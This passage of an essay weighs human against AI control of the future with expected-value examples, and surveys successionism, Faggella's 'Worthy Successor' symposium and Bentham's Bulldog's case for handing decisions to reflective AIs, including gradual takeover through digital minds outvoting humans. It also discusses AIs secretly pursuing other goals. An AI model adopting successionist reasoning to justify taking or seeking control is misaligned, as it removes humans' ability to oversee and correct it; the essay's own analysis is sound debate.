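Suppose Carol thinks that an AI's future is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.1, an average of 0.55, and that a human future is worth 0.5 if humans never hand over control. If she has to choose once and for all, she should choose the AI. But if humans keep control, discover which kind of AI they have, and hand over only to the good kind, the result is worth

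0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Humans may not reflect properly and act on the answer. If the chance that they do is q, keeping control is worth 0.5 + 0.25q, which is more than 0.55 only when q is above 0.2. When q is lower, the option is worth too little because people probably won't use it.

Forethought doubts whether people would take an AI's moral advice, which suggests that q might be low. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) shares these doubts in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, observing that people already spend very little time working out how to do the most good with their careers.

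Barnett objects instead that the argument makes human control look neutral when it is not. He argues that everyone alive today will be replaced anyway, either by the next generation of humans or by AIs, and that calling only the first "keeping our options open" assumes that human values are special. Greenblatt partly agreed, saying that human control keeps options open for someone like Carol only if humans will see things somewhat as she does and choose sensibly.

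But there is still a difference that does not depend on favouring humans. The next generation can decide to hand over to AIs, while a misaligned AI that has taken control will probably never decide to hand over to anyone. Carol needs this option value to justify preferring humans only if the AI looks about as good as they do to begin with. If she thinks its future has a 5% chance of being worth 1 and a 95% chance of being worth 0.1, its expected value is 0.145, and she should prefer the humans even if they never reflect.

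### AI as a better heir

*Successionists* do not want to keep the choice open for long. They believe that AI could be a morally better heir than humanity, and that we should want it to replace us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium on how to create a "Worthy Successor", organised by AI market researcher Dan Faggella. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella called him brave and said that most people in the room disagreed. The symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, according to a newsletter version of the article, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*.

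Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that successionists are few but very influential.

Critics have tried to explain why successionism appeals to people who build AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that dwelling on human cruelty and stupidity makes the prospect of being replaced less painful. This may be true, but a comforting belief can also be correct. *Why I am not a successionist* objects more directly. It accepts building a worthy AI successor if extinction were nearly certain anyway, but rejects choosing one because it would be better than our own descendants. Carol cannot object on those grounds, since she gives no extra weight to descendants. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* came closer to her position, accepting that many versions of successionism are obviously bad but thinking it too early to rule out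 every version.

Much then depends on what would make an heir worthy. The criteria in *Should The Future Be Human?* are consciousness, many distinct individuals instead of a single hive mind, and art, philosophy and curiosity. Intelligence alone would produce only some of these. A paperclip maximiser would study physics because it would help make paperclips, but it might have no use for music.

Bentham's Bulldog has made the most detailed proposal for choosing such an heir, based on the same low opinion of human reflection. On this view, the best possible future depends on hard questions that philosophers still disagree about, such as whether it is better to create a huge number of barely happy people or a smaller number of very happy ones. Humans will probably never settle these questions, and might ignore the answers if they had them. People could design AIs to be wiser and more compassionate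 than any human, and these AIs could think fast enough to handle a crisis. Humans should therefore eventually let AIs make most of the important decisions, as long as those AIs keep examining their values and changing them for good reasons.

The proposal is also meant to protect what humans want. As in Carol's trade with Ben, people could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources. Control could pass gradually, without a coup or a formal handover, if governments gave digital minds the vote and those minds then came to outnumber humans.

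Before any of this happens, however, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals. The AIs should also have stable preferences, do philosophy better than the best humans, and have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. The blogger says giving a misaligned AI control of the world would be extremely bad.

Faggella's hope for a worthy successor has the same limit. Somebody could build a worthy AI, but it does not follow that an AI whose training has failed would be worthy. People who would gladly hand over to a worthy AI therefore still have a reason to stop a misaligned one from taking over. A misaligned AI might be wise and kind by luck, but neither successionism nor the proposal for reflective AIs makes this more likely.

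The proposal even gives Carol a reason to prefer human control for now, because somebody has to choose and test the AIs. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without a careful handover would be worth less than 1% of the best one. Suppose it is worth exactly 1%, and there is a 10% chance that humans eventually hand over to AIs that produce the best future. Human control is then worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

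and more than nine tenths of that comes from the chance that humans will one day give control away.
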